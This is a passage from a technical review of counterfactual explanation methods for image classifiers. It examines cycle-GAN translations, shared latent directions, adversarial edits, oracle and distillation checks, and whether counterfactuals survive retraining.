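No classifier appears in any of this. But if the translation is good, its outputs are distributed like real diseased scans, and then

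$$\text{FR}_{\text{target}} = P\bigl(f(A(x)) = y'\bigr) \approx P\bigl(f(u) = y'\bigr)$$

The right-hand side is the share of real diseased scans that the classifier recognises. A classifier that recognises 95% of them will show a flip rate of about 95%, whether it uses the lesion, the tint or the brightness. The flip rate therefore measures the classifier's accuracy on diseased scans. Two classifiers that use entirely different features would get identical counterfactuals, so the counterfactuals cannot explain how either one makes its predictions.

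Zia, Nisar and Murtaza (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*, present this independence from the classifier as an advantage. They want to show all the visible effects of a disease, and object that classifier-based methods find only the regions that influence the classifier. Their cycle-GAN translates diseased scans into healthy ones, and another network learns the map of changes that turns one into the other. They tested it on synthetic images, a tuberculosis dataset and brain-tumour scans. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) also builds on a cycle-GAN to produce a tumour-free counterpart of a scan and a map of the changes. This design is sensible for marking the extent of a tumour, but the result describes the difference between diseased and healthy scans, so an auditor would be mistaken to read it as an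 account of a classifier.

In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) separate finding how classes differ in the data from finding what a classifier uses. One of their tasks is to classify electron-microscope images of fruit-fly synapses by the neurotransmitter each synapse releases. A network can do this accurately but human experts can't, so the experts would like to know what the network has found. Eckstein and colleagues train a cycle-GAN for each pair of classes, independently of the classifier, and say that the translated pairs show "data-intrinsic class differences". To find what the classifier uses, they add a separate step that masks parts of the translation.

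Their procedure doesn't use the classifier until the filtering step, which discards a translated image if the classifier gives the target class a score below 0.8. Every pair they keep is therefore valid by selection. They acknowledge that the translation may fail for a large fraction of inputs, and that keeping only the successes could bias the results. GANs also tend to reproduce only part of the variety in their training data, so some distinguishing features may never appear. The filter can't remove unnecessary changes from the images it keeps.

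*Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Kumar et al., 2023) instead involves the classifier in training the cycle-GAN. The two generators are trained to produce images that the classifier puts in the target class, that change as little as possible, and that can be translated back to the original. The difference between the original and the edited image is then read as a map of what contributed most to the changed decision. The edits can now depend on the classifier, but the validity requirement does little to make them selective, because any accurate classifier already puts a fully translated image in the target class. Removing irrelevant changes is left to the minimal-change requirement. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) adds that, with generative explainers, it can be hard to tell whether an edited image reflects the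 classifier's decision boundary, the generator's own assumptions about images, or artefacts of the optimisation.

### One latent direction for a whole dataset

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, give the classifier a much larger role. They use a diffusion autoencoder, a generative model that represents each image by two codes. A short code, typically 512 numbers, holds most of what the image shows. The other is as large as the image and holds details such as the arrangement of single strands of hair. Moving the short code along a fixed direction changes the decoded image. Earlier work had found directions that add a moustache to any face, and Sobieski and Biecek asked whether some directions also flip a given classifier's decision on any image.

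They search for such a direction with a single source image. They make many small random changes to its short code, keep the detail code fixed, and decode each result into a picture. For each picture they record the classifier's score and a standard measure of how different it looks from the source. A small proxy network with five layers then learns to predict both numbers from the code. The classifier's internals can stay hidden, because the gradient comes from the proxy:

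$$d_g = \nabla_{z}\,\bigl(p_f(z) + \lambda\, p_s(z)\bigr)$$

Here $z$ is the short code, $p_f$ the predicted score for the current class, $p_s$ the predicted visual difference, and $\lambda$ the weight on that difference. Moving against $d_g$ lowers the combined quantity fastest. Sobieski and Biecek call this a g-direction. To edit any other image, they reuse the same direction $v$, try evenly spaced step sizes $\alpha$, and keep the one with the best combination of low score and small visible change for that image.

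On the two sets of celebrity portraits, one direction per task flipped 97.2% and 97.5% of predictions about smiling, and 96.0% of predictions about age on both sets. On chest X-rays, the rates were 91.4% for lung opacity, 91.1% for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), 89.4% for support devices, 78.3% for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and 74.7% for lung lesions. The X-ray results show that a single direction can fail to flip a real network's prediction, even when the explainer can choose the step for every image.

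Sobieski and Biecek then repeated the search for the age classifier from five arbitrary source images and tried each direction on 128 portraits. The mean flip rate was 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and they conclude that the choice of source image hardly affects the numbers. But they also found that the five directions changed the faces in markedly different ways. All altered the skin, while their effects on the eyes and chin varied. As in the tint example, several different edits had nearly the same flip rate on the same classifier, so the flip rate could not show which edit came closest to the features the classifier uses.

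The same holds for a second family of directions, the h-directions. These are the directions along which the combined quantity curves most, computed from the proxy's second derivatives, and they are at right angles to one another by construction. For smiling on the higher-resolution portraits, the best three flipped the prediction for 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of 128 images. Choosing the best of 12 others for each image flipped 94.1%. Sobieski and Biecek use h-directions to offer a viewer more than one explanation, and the edits do look different. However, the number of successful directions does not show how many features the classifier uses, since the two edits in the tint example were also at right angles and only one feature mattered.

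This procedure, unlike a cycle-GAN trained on its own, would give a different direction for a classifier that responded differently to the perturbed pictures. However, Sobieski and Biecek found it difficult to name one attribute that an age direction changed in every portrait. The direction altered the skin and mouth in one woman and mainly the upper lip in two men. The researchers were surprised by the change to the lip and suggest it occurs because moustaches are common in pictures of older people. That is a reasonable guess about what the classifier learned, but the changed predictions don't test it.

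### Hair colour, makeup and sex in one edit

Bender and colleagues, whose blond-hair example showed this kind of mixing, consider it a defect of using one direction per classifier. They argue that when the classifier uses a shortcut, moving straight across its decision boundary changes several correlated attributes.

The mixing can also come from the generative model. Suppose blondness and makeup are measured along unit vectors $u_h$ and $u_m$ in the model's latent space. For a classifier that uses only blondness, the shortest step across the decision boundary is along $u_h$. If that step has size $\alpha$, it also changes makeup by $\alpha\,(u_m \cdot u_h)$. When the two directions are 60 degrees apart, makeup changes half as much as blondness, so the edited picture would show added makeup even though the classifier does not use makeup.

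To test explainers, Bender and colleagues tied an irrelevant feature to the label in three training sets. In Square, a synthetic dataset, the label is the brightness of a small square and the irrelevant feature is the brightness of the background. In the portraits, the irrelevant feature is sex and the label is blond hair. In the tissue samples, the irrelevant feature is the hospital and the label is whether there is a tumour. The baseline with one direction per classifier is a diffusion autoencoder (DAE). Their own explainer, DiDAE, moves along one direction at a time from a dictionary of separate attributes. Sparsity and diversity are both scored out of 100 in these results. High sparsity means that the edit changed mainly one attribute, and diversity compares two counterfactuals for the same input.

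| Dataset | Stricter flip rate, DAE / DiDAE | Sparsity, DAE / DiDAE | Diversity, DAE / DiDAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.0% / 81.9% | 0.0 / 75.5 | 0.0 / 66.1 |
| Blond hair | 53.6% / 58.9% | 20.8 / 61.1 | 0.0 / 71.8 |
| Tumours | 41.8% / 58.3% | 16.4 / 31.5 | 0.0 / 7.9 |

On Square, DAE flipped no predictions in any of four runs, which is the only reason its other scores there are zero. Bender and colleagues blame DAE's fixed step size, the lack of any adjustment to the range of the data, and an encoder trained jointly with the generator. In the terms of the linear example, $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$ may have stayed below $m$ for every input. A step that is too short fails along any direction, even one that changes only one attribute, so this result is not evidence that DAE's direction mixed attributes.

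In the blond hair results, DAE flipped nearly as many predictions as DiDAE, but its edits changed hair and sex together, and its sparsity was about a third of DiDAE's. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison somewhat favours DiDAE, because the network that measured the changes was trained on the same annotations as DiDAE's dictionary. DiDAE did not have this advantage on the tumour data, where its lead in sparsity was smaller.

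Bender and colleagues use DAE to represent Global Counterfactual Directions and two similar explainers because each produces one edit direction per classifier. DAE scores zero for diversity because two attempts along one direction produce the same edit. But Sobieski and Biecek choose a step size for each image in Global Counterfactual Directions, so it may not share DAE's failure on Square, and their h-directions provide edits beyond the single g-direction. Comparing the two explainers directly would be more informative than using DAE as a substitute.

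The portraits also show that flip rate can be higher for edits that change several attributes at once. The blond-hair classifier relied on both hair and sex. When DiDAE changed only one of them, the other still pushed the prediction towards the original class, and Bender and colleagues describe the outcome as close to a coin toss. Changing both flips the prediction reliably. In a linear classifier their contributions add up, since $w \cdot v$ is a sum over features. SCE, an explainer from some of the same researchers, reached 96.5% on a stricter measure of flip rate for this task, with a sparsity of only 29.5. Anyone choosing by flip rate would prefer SCE to DiDAE, even though DiDAE's edits make it easier to see the effect of a single attribute.

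### Splitting a shared direction or weighting its parts

*Explaining in Style* also uses directions shared by all images, but requires each direction to change one visible attribute. Its criticism of smooth transformations from one class to another is that they change all the attributes at once. Its method, StylEx, first trains a generator that receives the classifier's output for each image. A loss penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs on the original and on the reconstruction. This training forces the generator to represent details that matter to the classifier, even small ones.

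A procedure called AttFind then searches the generator's style coordinates, the internal numbers that control how an image looks. It raises and lowers each coordinate on every image and measures the average effect on the target class's score. It drops any coordinate that raises the score in both directions, selects the one with the largest effect as an attribute, and sets aside the images whose scores changed enough. It repeats this on the remaining images until none are left or it has found enough attributes. The table gives the share of 1,000 images whose predictions flipped after changes to at most ten attributes.

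| Classifier | Generator trained with the classifier | Generator trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |

Without the classifier, the retinal generator produced only healthy eyes, so it could not show the disease. For faces, including the classifier made almost no difference, presumably because a generator has to reproduce faces accurately anyway. The 25% for cats and dogs reflects how many ways the two animals differ, and StylEx needed 40 attributes to flip the prediction for 94% of those images. An explainer that returned any correctly classified photograph of a dog would flip the prediction for every cat, so here too the less informative explainer gets the higher score.

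Participants could also recognise the attributes. After seeing two animations of one attribute, they had to pick out the same attribute in a further pair. They were right 92% to 98% of the time across four classifiers, compared with 65% to 91% for attributes chosen by an earlier method. When another group described the top attribute for perceived age, every participant used the word "glasses". These results are the strongest case for shared directions, because they support a statement about the classifier's general behaviour that would not be obvious from any collection of unrelated edits.

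Sobieski and Biecek take another course and pair the direction with an attribution map, which scores each pixel by its importance to the decision. They decode a series of pictures along the direction, from the edited image $x'$ back to the original $x$. With $K$ steps and $f$ now standing for the classifier's score, pixel $i$ receives

$$A_i = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{f(x^{(k+1)}) - f(x^{(k)})}{x_i^{(k+1)} - x_i^{(k)}}$$

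and a step on which the pixel doesn't move counts as zero. In their example of a smiling woman, the edit had also touched her eyes, nose and hair clip. The map emphasised the teeth and the tip of the nose and gave almost nothing to the other changes.

However, the formula does not isolate a pixel's own effect. The numerator is the change in score from moving all the pixels together, so it is the same for every pixel. If a pixel moves by equal amounts at each step, the expression reduces to $f(x) - f(x')$, whatever the pixel shows. In the tint example, where all three features move evenly, lesion, tint and brightness would each receive −0.4, although only tint has any effect. The true gradients would give −0.4 to tint and zero to the others. Pixels in decoded pictures seldom move so evenly, but the differences between pixels in the smile map still depend on when each pixel moved. They are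 weak evidence of what the classifier used, even though the map looks sensible.

Later in 2024 the same two researchers, now part of a larger team, took a stricter view in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024). They show an edit that changes the prediction for a photograph from "jay" to "bulbul", another bird. The edit alters the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so they consider it close to impossible to say why the prediction changed. They propose choosing a region beforehand and leaving every pixel outside it untouched. If only the head is edited and the prediction changes, something in the new head was enough to change it.

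This narrows the possibilities, but it doesn't show that the classifier normally relies on the chosen region. Sobieski and colleagues also randomly paired images with irregular regions, each covering 10% to 20% of the picture, and let their explainer repaint only those regions. It still flipped 87.6% of predictions between zebra and sorrel horse, 96.6% between cheetah and cougar, and 96.9% between two breeds of cat. Repainting nearly any region could therefore change the prediction. Restricting edits to a region also can't separate properties that occupy the same pixels, as the scanner's tint and the lesion do. Bender and colleagues raise this objection to explainers that separate features by location.

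### What a shared direction establishes

If editing along one direction changes the prediction for every input in a dataset, the classifier must respond to something that the edits change. In the tint example, the first edit changes lesion size, tint and brightness, so the flipped predictions show that at least one of these matters, alone or in combination. If the direction had changed only tint, they would have shown that tint matters. Flipped predictions are therefore more informative when the direction changes fewer features.

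For a linear classifier with weights $w$, if the explainer is free to choose the step size, success along $v$ shows only that $w \cdot v$ is positive. Half of all possible directions for $w$ meet this condition, so with 512 features, even a perfect flip rate on a million images leaves half of them open. Flipping more images along $v$ does not rule out any others, but flipping images along a different direction can.

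A shared direction works well for comparing inputs with one another. In a linear classifier, an input with shortfall $m$ needs a step of just over $m / (w \cdot v)$. Since $w \cdot v$ is the same for every input, an input that needs three times the step of another has three times the shortfall, whatever $v$ is. Ley and colleagues compare these distances to ask whether a classifier makes it harder for one group than for another to obtain a favourable decision. They recommend using the same random directions for both groups, since separate draws could create a difference by chance.

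In a user study, sixteen machine-learning practitioners looked for bias in two classifiers, eight using GLOBE-CE and eight using AReS, an older explainer that applies one fixed change to many inputs. Seven of the eight GLOBE-CE users described the bias correctly in one classifier, and four did in the other. None of the AReS users described the bias correctly in either classifier. The study was small, but it tested a question that can be answered using distances along a shared direction.

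The same distances do not show what caused the prediction to change. A healthy image with a tint of 0.2 is 0.3 short of the threshold, and one with a tint of 0.4 is 0.1 short. The first needs three times the step of the second, whether the edit enlarges the lesion or shrinks it.

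## Edits too slight to mean anything, and checking them on a second classifier

An edit can also change the prediction while changing almost nothing a person would notice. An attacker can add a faint, noise-like pattern to a photograph so that a network that had classified it correctly confidently gives a different class. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example and have mostly studied such examples as a security problem. Each one is also a valid counterfactual, so an explainer that returned only adversarial examples could have a flip rate of 100%.

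DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its class. Wachter and colleagues (2017) describe the result as "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) give the same formula for finding counterfactuals and adversarial examples, which is to minimize the distance from the original input to one with a different class. That search can return a higher income for a loan application, but it tends to return noise when run on the pixels of a photograph.

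### Why the nearest input is often noise

In a linear classifier, tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose an image has $n$ pixels and none may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The score rises most if every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that its weight favours, and the rise is then

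$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, n\, \bar{m}$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average size of a weight. The rise grows with the number of pixels, although no single pixel has moved by more than $\varepsilon$.

Suppose a linear classifier scores a picture of 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is 0.02 or −0.02. Moving each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, which nobody would notice, adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. Redrawing the mouth might change 400 pixels by 0.3 each, which would add at most 400 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 2.4. If a rise of just under 2 is enough to flip the prediction, both edits can flip it. But the Euclidean distance is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 for the noise and 0.3 × √400 = 6 for the mouth, so a search for the nearest input would pick the noise.

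The sum of absolute differences, which Wachter and colleagues recommend, removes most of this advantage. It is 100 for the noise and 120 for the mouth, and both edits raise the score by the same amount per unit of distance. The search then favours the pixels with the largest weights, which need not form a mouth. Browne and Swift cite an experiment in which changing a single pixel could move most images into at least one other class. This edit is as sparse as possible, and a viewer can see it, but it doesn't help anyone understand the decision.

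The linear argument is incomplete for deep networks. Its main assumption is that the network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test in which this assumption failed. The path between the two images crossed many linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction did. The arithmetic still shows why a small distance doesn't protect against adversarial edits, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are so easy to fool.

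Wachter and colleagues argued that adversarial examples differ from useful counterfactuals because the attacks used unsuitable distance measures and because the altered images lay slightly outside the "space of real-images", so they did not describe a possible world. Browne and Swift answer the first point with the single-pixel result. To the second, they reply that adversarial images still fool networks after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera. They think the difference lies in what the features mean. An applicant can understand income by itself, but nobody can make sense of the brightness of a single pixel. This explains why people can use one kind of counterfactual and not the other, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to score a thousand edited images. Wachter and colleagues thought further research was needed before anyone could rely on counterfactuals to explain image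 classification.

The overlap extends beyond images. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular explainers and popular attacks are equivalent. They also derive upper limits on how far apart the two kinds of solution can be, and check these on several real-world datasets.

### Scores that preferred the slighter edit

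In 2021, Hvilshøj and colleagues tested whether the usual scores distinguish slight, meaningless edits from informative ones. They chose three explainers that differ in how much they change the image. The first, here called pixel search, applies the method of Wachter and colleagues directly to pixels. The second, prototype search, also follows the classifier's gradient, as pixel search does, but uses an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it) to steer the edit towards a typical member of the target class. The third, ECINN, makes larger, more realistic changes. Hvilshøj and colleagues used the first two to explain an ordinary convolutional network and ECINN to explain its own reversible one, so, as they acknowledge, the comparison can't show which explainer is best.

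The FakeMNIST dataset is made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by giving each picture a random label and colouring a strip of ten pixels in the top left corner to match it. Only the strip predicts the label, so it is clear which pixels should change. ECINN changed the strip and left the digit alone, while pixel search and prototype search altered both.

Hvilshøj and colleagues count those alterations as errors by the explainers. That is the most likely interpretation, but FakeMNIST controls only which features predict the label in the data. A network trained on it could still respond to odd changes in the digit area, and an edit that exploited such a response would be faithful to that network.

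On ordinary digits, slight edits often scored better. Hvilshøj and colleagues show a 7 with two counterfactuals aimed at 9, one that still looks like a 7 and one that looks like a 9. Their distance measure, the sum of absolute differences plus the Euclidean distance, was about ten times better for the first. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of realism, compares a network's internal codes for a set of edited images with its codes for real ones. Pixel search also had a better FID than ECINN on MNIST, although people found it harder to tell which digit the pixel-search images were meant to show.

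Two further measures, IM1 and IM2, assess realism by how well autoencoders rebuild the edited image. IM1 divides the error of an autoencoder trained on the target class by the error of one trained on the original class. IM2 compares the target-class autoencoder with one trained on all classes. In one case a nearly black image scored better on IM2 than a recognisable 8, presumably because a black image is easy to rebuild. On celebrity portraits, all three explainers had almost the same scores on each measure.

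### The oracle score and the Label Variation Score

The two remedies in the same study rest on an assumption that slight adversarial changes are specific to one trained network. If so, a second network should not respond to them. For the oracle score, Hvilshøj and colleagues trained a second classifier $o$, the oracle, with the same architecture as the ordinary network but new random initial weights. They then measured how often it agreed with the explained classifier $f$ on the set $C$ of valid counterfactuals:

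$$\text{Oracle} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x') = o(x')\bigr]$$

They describe this as the share of counterfactuals that both classifiers put in the target class. The equation matches that description when there are two classes, but with ten digits it also counts cases where both classifiers choose the same wrong digit.

| Dataset | Score | Pixel search | Prototype search | ECINN |
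|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeMNIST | Flip rate | 68.1% | 84.1% | 100% |
| | Distance | 11.6 | 47.4 | 6.8 |
| | Oracle score | 88.3% | 55.5% | 99.98% |
| MNIST | Distance | 16.1 | 42.8 | 99.2 |
| | FID (lower is better) | 50.2 | 308.4 | 90.7 |
| | Oracle score | 73.4% | 37.7% | 93.1% |
| Portraits, makeup | Flip rate | 96.1% | 81.1% | 99.3% |
| | Distance | 147 | 344 | 684 |
| | FID (lower is better) | 205.6 | 484.1 | 98.4 |
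| | Oracle score | 82.8% | 32.8% | 89.9% |

On MNIST and the portraits, pixel search has by far the smallest distance, but ECINN has the highest oracle score. Prototype search has the largest drop from the first classifier to the oracle. It flipped 81.1% of the portraits on the first classifier, but only 32.8% of those also flipped on the oracle, so about 27% of all the portraits flipped on both. Pixel search flipped 80% of the portraits on both classifiers, and ECINN flipped 89%.

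The score can depend heavily on the choice of oracle. Hvilshøj and colleagues repeated the MNIST evaluation with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 instead of from −0.5 to 0.5, which meant training new oracles. The counterfactuals were the same apart from the scaling, yet the oracle score for pixel search fell from 73.4% to 48.3%. ECINN's score hardly changed, from 93.1% to 91.9%. The ranking of the explainers, however, stayed the same when the researchers trained ten oracles from different starting points. An auditor can therefore trust a ranking more than a single percentage, and should preferably use several second classifiers.

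The other remedy, the Label Variation Score, is for data with several labels per image. The researchers train a separate oracle $o_l$ for each label $l$, and measure how much its output changes between the original and the counterfactual:

$$\text{LVS}_l = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} d_{\text{JS}}\bigl[\,o_l(x)\,\|\,o_l(x')\,\bigr]$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs and $d_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. For an edit that adds makeup to a face, the score should be high for "makeup" and low for "smiling", and it may reasonably be high for "lipstick" too.

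That is roughly what happened with ECINN on the portraits. It had larger effects on makeup, lipstick and attractiveness than on smiling and high cheekbones. Prototype search had smaller effects on all the labels, which suggests that its edits were meaningful only to the network it was explaining. On FakeMNIST, the score for the original digit labels was zero for ECINN and high for the other two methods, so the score detected their needless changes to the digits.

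However, a high score on an unrelated label may mean that the explainer changed something irrelevant, or that the classifier uses smiling to detect makeup, in which case an auditor needs to see the change. The score also misses changes in anything that nobody has labelled.

### Training a second classifier to imitate the first

In 2025, Bender and colleagues changed the procedure by creating the second classifier through distillation. They start a new network from different random weights and train it to reproduce the first classifier's outputs. They then run both networks on the counterfactuals and count how many of the first network's flips the second reproduces.

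For auditing a classifier, a second classifier trained to imitate it is a better check than one trained on the true labels. If the audited classifier detects smiles by a watermark in the corner, an edit to the watermark correctly reveals this. A second classifier trained on clean portraits would respond to mouths, so the edit would fail the check. One trained to imitate the audited classifier on portraits with watermarks will probably learn the same shortcut, so the edit should change its prediction too.

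The non-adversarial rate (NA) is the share of flips that carry over to the second classifier:

$$\text{NA} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped on both}}}{N_{\text{flipped on the first}}}$$

Because the NA leaves out failed flips, it can flatter an explainer that rarely succeeds. The stricter flip rate that Bender and colleagues use in their 2026 paper, the non-adversarial flip rate (NAFR), divides by all $N$ inputs instead:

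$$\text{NAFR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x'_i) = y'_i\bigr] \cdot \mathbf{1}\bigl[f_{\text{sur}}(x'_i) = y'_i\bigr]$$

Here $f_{\text{sur}}$ is the imitation. In the earlier example of 200 inputs, 120 counterfactuals reached the target class. If 90 of them also reach it on the imitation, the NA is 75% and the NAFR is 45%. One small flaw is that the formula counts a flip even when the imitation had already put the original image in the target class. An auditor can fix this by counting only inputs on which the two classifiers agreed before the edit.

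The 2025 results on CelebA portraits with no planted shortcut show how much a flip rate can hide. SCE is Bender and colleagues' own explainer, and FastDiME is a faster variant of DiME. The last column is the product of the first two, which is the share of all portraits that flipped on both classifiers.

| Task | Explainer | Flip rate | NA | Flipped on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | DiME | 92.0% | 64.1% | 59% |
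| | SCE | 91.0% | 97.8% | 89% |
| | FastDiME | 75.0% | 52.3% | 39% |
| | ACE | 51.0% | 80.4% | 41% |
| Smiling | DiME | 100% | 91.0% | 91% |
| | SCE | 81.0% | 92.6% | 75% |
| | FastDiME | 100% | 78.0% | 78% |
| | ACE | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97% |

DiME and SCE have almost the same flip rate on blond hair, but more than a third of DiME's flips disappear on the second classifier, compared with about one in 45 of SCE's. Nearly all the rates in the table are consistent with a test on 100 portraits. If the test was that small, the margin of error around DiME's 64.1% is about 10 points either way, much smaller than the gap between DiME and SCE.

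The order is different for smiling. ACE has the highest NA, and SCE has the lowest share of flips on both classifiers because it failed to flip 19% of the portraits in the first place. An explainer's result on one task evidently does not reliably predict its result on another, even with the same faces.

SCE's high NA also comes partly from its design. Bender and colleagues argue that other explainers can get caught in small local irregularities of the classifier, even when a generative model keeps the images realistic. SCE therefore follows the gradient of a smoothed imitation of the classifier and stops once the original classifier's prediction has flipped. NA is then measured on another imitation with different starting weights. Edits found with the help of one imitation are more likely to work on another, just as an explainer trained for validity is more likely to achieve a high flip rate.

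### Patterns that fool both classifiers

Passing the check does not prove that an edit is meaningful, because some meaningless patterns carry over from one network to another. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced fixed, barely visible patterns. Adding the same one to any photograph makes a network misclassify it with high probability, and the pattern also works well on other networks. An explainer that added such a pattern to every input could score highly on flip rate, NA and NAFR without showing a viewer anything.

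Bender and colleagues raise this problem with their own scores in the 2026 paper. They add that if the pattern also affects the network that measures sparsity and diversity, it can score well on both. They exempt only a test of whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. As a practical example, they give their earlier explainer, SCE, which often flipped the prediction on portraits by painting masks and textures that no longer looked like part of a face. Those edits carried over to the second classifier, and Bender and colleagues attribute SCE's high NA and NAFR to them.

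The check also doesn't help with edits of the whole input, such as the stored prototype. If a classifier uses only the scanner's tint, a good imitation of it would use the tint too, so both edits in that example would get a perfect NA. The check can detect a flip that depends on one network's particular weights, but when a flip carries over to the second classifier, it can't identify which of several visible changes caused the flip.

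### Flips that fail to carry over

A flip that the second classifier doesn't reproduce can still be worth keeping, because the explained classifier did change its prediction. If a hospital is using that classifier, the flip is a fact about the hospital's network. Whether it is informative depends on why adversarial patterns work, which researchers still dispute.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these patterns do predict the true label. They call a feature useful if it correlates with that label, and robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst small change allowed. A useful but non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small to see. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize it for using such features.

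Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added a slight adversarial pattern to each training image so that a standard classifier predicted a different, chosen class, then relabelled the image as that class. To a person the resulting collection looks mislabelled, with a dog marked as a cat, for example. A new network trained only on these images achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The adversarial patterns were the only consistent link between the images and their new labels, so they must have contained information that a network can use to recognise real cats and dogs.

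Without altering the classifier, Jeanneret and colleagues' ACE passes adversarial attacks through a diffusion model, which removes the noise-like part and leaves changes that a person can interpret. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some of the noise that ACE and similar explainers remove was a feature the classifier relied on. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can be both readable and faithful only if researchers also change how the classifier is trained.

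The patterns do look like noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as meaningless to humans, unlike the recognisable edges and colours of robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but are closely connected to meaningful ones, while others respond to artefacts of the dataset. On this account, a noise-like edit could be a fragment of something a person would recognise.

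Ilyas and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples don't use predictive features at all. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights, and propose a way to detect them. They train four more networks in the same way from different random starting points and average their outputs. Call that average $\tilde f$. The score for an edit is

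$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\bigl(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\bigr)}{\rho}$$

where the numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the averaged outputs before and after the edit, and $\rho$ is the typical distance between real images of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the edit changed the averaged output as much as swapping in a real image of the other class would. A score near 0 means that the other networks hardly responded, so the edit exploited a bug.

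On CIFAR-10, a sizable share of the successful attacks were bugs when the permitted change was very small. At higher limits, most attacks used predictive features. The smallest edits that flip a prediction are the most likely to be bugs, and a search for the nearest input is designed to find those edits.

Crawford and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of edit survive the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. After these alterations, the network still assigned the target class to 95.1% of ordinary adversarial images. It did so for 3.9% of the images designed not to carry over to other networks, and returned 85.7% of them to their original class. An auditor could use this test as a further check without a second classifier, provided the network was trained with such alterations. Crawford and colleagues caution that there is probably no sharp boundary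 between the two kinds.

A flip that fails to carry over to a second classifier is therefore most likely a bug. It matters to anyone defending the network against tampering, but it reveals little about how the network classified the unedited image. If an edit that looks like noise causes a flip that does carry over, it may involve a feature the network uses all the time, even though no viewer can name it.

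### Advice that must survive a new classifier

Researchers also test counterfactuals on a second classifier to see whether the advice would still hold if the first were replaced. Suppose a bank tells an applicant with five credit cards that it would approve a loan if they had three. The applicant cancels two cards and reapplies, but by then the bank has replaced its classifier. The applicant needs to know whether the advice still holds, and doesn't much care how well it described the old classifier.

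Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, distinguish understanding a classifier from recommending a course of action, and study only the second. They generate counterfactuals for a classifier $f$ and measure the share that get the same prediction from a competing classifier $g$. This share is calculated in the same way as the oracle score, but $g$ represents a classifier that the bank might plausibly use next. It can have different settings or be of a different type, such as a random forest instead of a linear classifier. On two credit datasets, an explainer that kept its suggestions close to real data nearly always had a higher share than two that looked for the smallest change, but applicants had to change more to follow its suggestions.

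A counterfactual can stop working when the model is retrained, even on identical data. A random forest classifies by a majority vote of many decision trees, each trained with some randomness. In *Don't Explain Noise*, Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022) found the exact nearest counterfactuals for forests of 100 trees, retrained each forest on the same data, and checked whether the counterfactuals still worked. Across eight datasets, the share that still worked ranged from 17% to 92% and averaged 48%.

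The analysis by Forel and colleagues predicts an average near 50%. The search for the nearest counterfactual stops as soon as half the trees vote for the target class. If each newly trained tree has an even chance of voting for that class, a new forest will assign the edited input to it only about half the time. Adding trees doesn't help, because the search still stops at the halfway point. Forel and colleagues instead require a larger majority. By their formula, about 57 of 100 trees must vote for the target class for the input to have a 90% chance of keeping that classification after retraining. In their tests, this made the counterfactuals much more reliable on most datasets and increased their distance from the original input only slightly. Keeping the edits close to real data did not make them much more reliable, which conflicts with the credit results of Pawelczyk and colleagues.

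Forel and colleagues go further and argue that a counterfactual that doesn't survive retraining explains only noise. That objection is fair if the auditor wants to know what a forest generally learns from these data, but too strong if the question is why this forest rejected this applicant, since the random details of its training were part of the reason. The second classifier should therefore be chosen to suit the question. An imitation of the current classifier can help check an explanation of it, but advice to the applicant needs testing on classifiers trained as the bank would train its next one, from real outcomes and perhaps newer data.

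## Whether closeness, sparsity and realism repair the criterion

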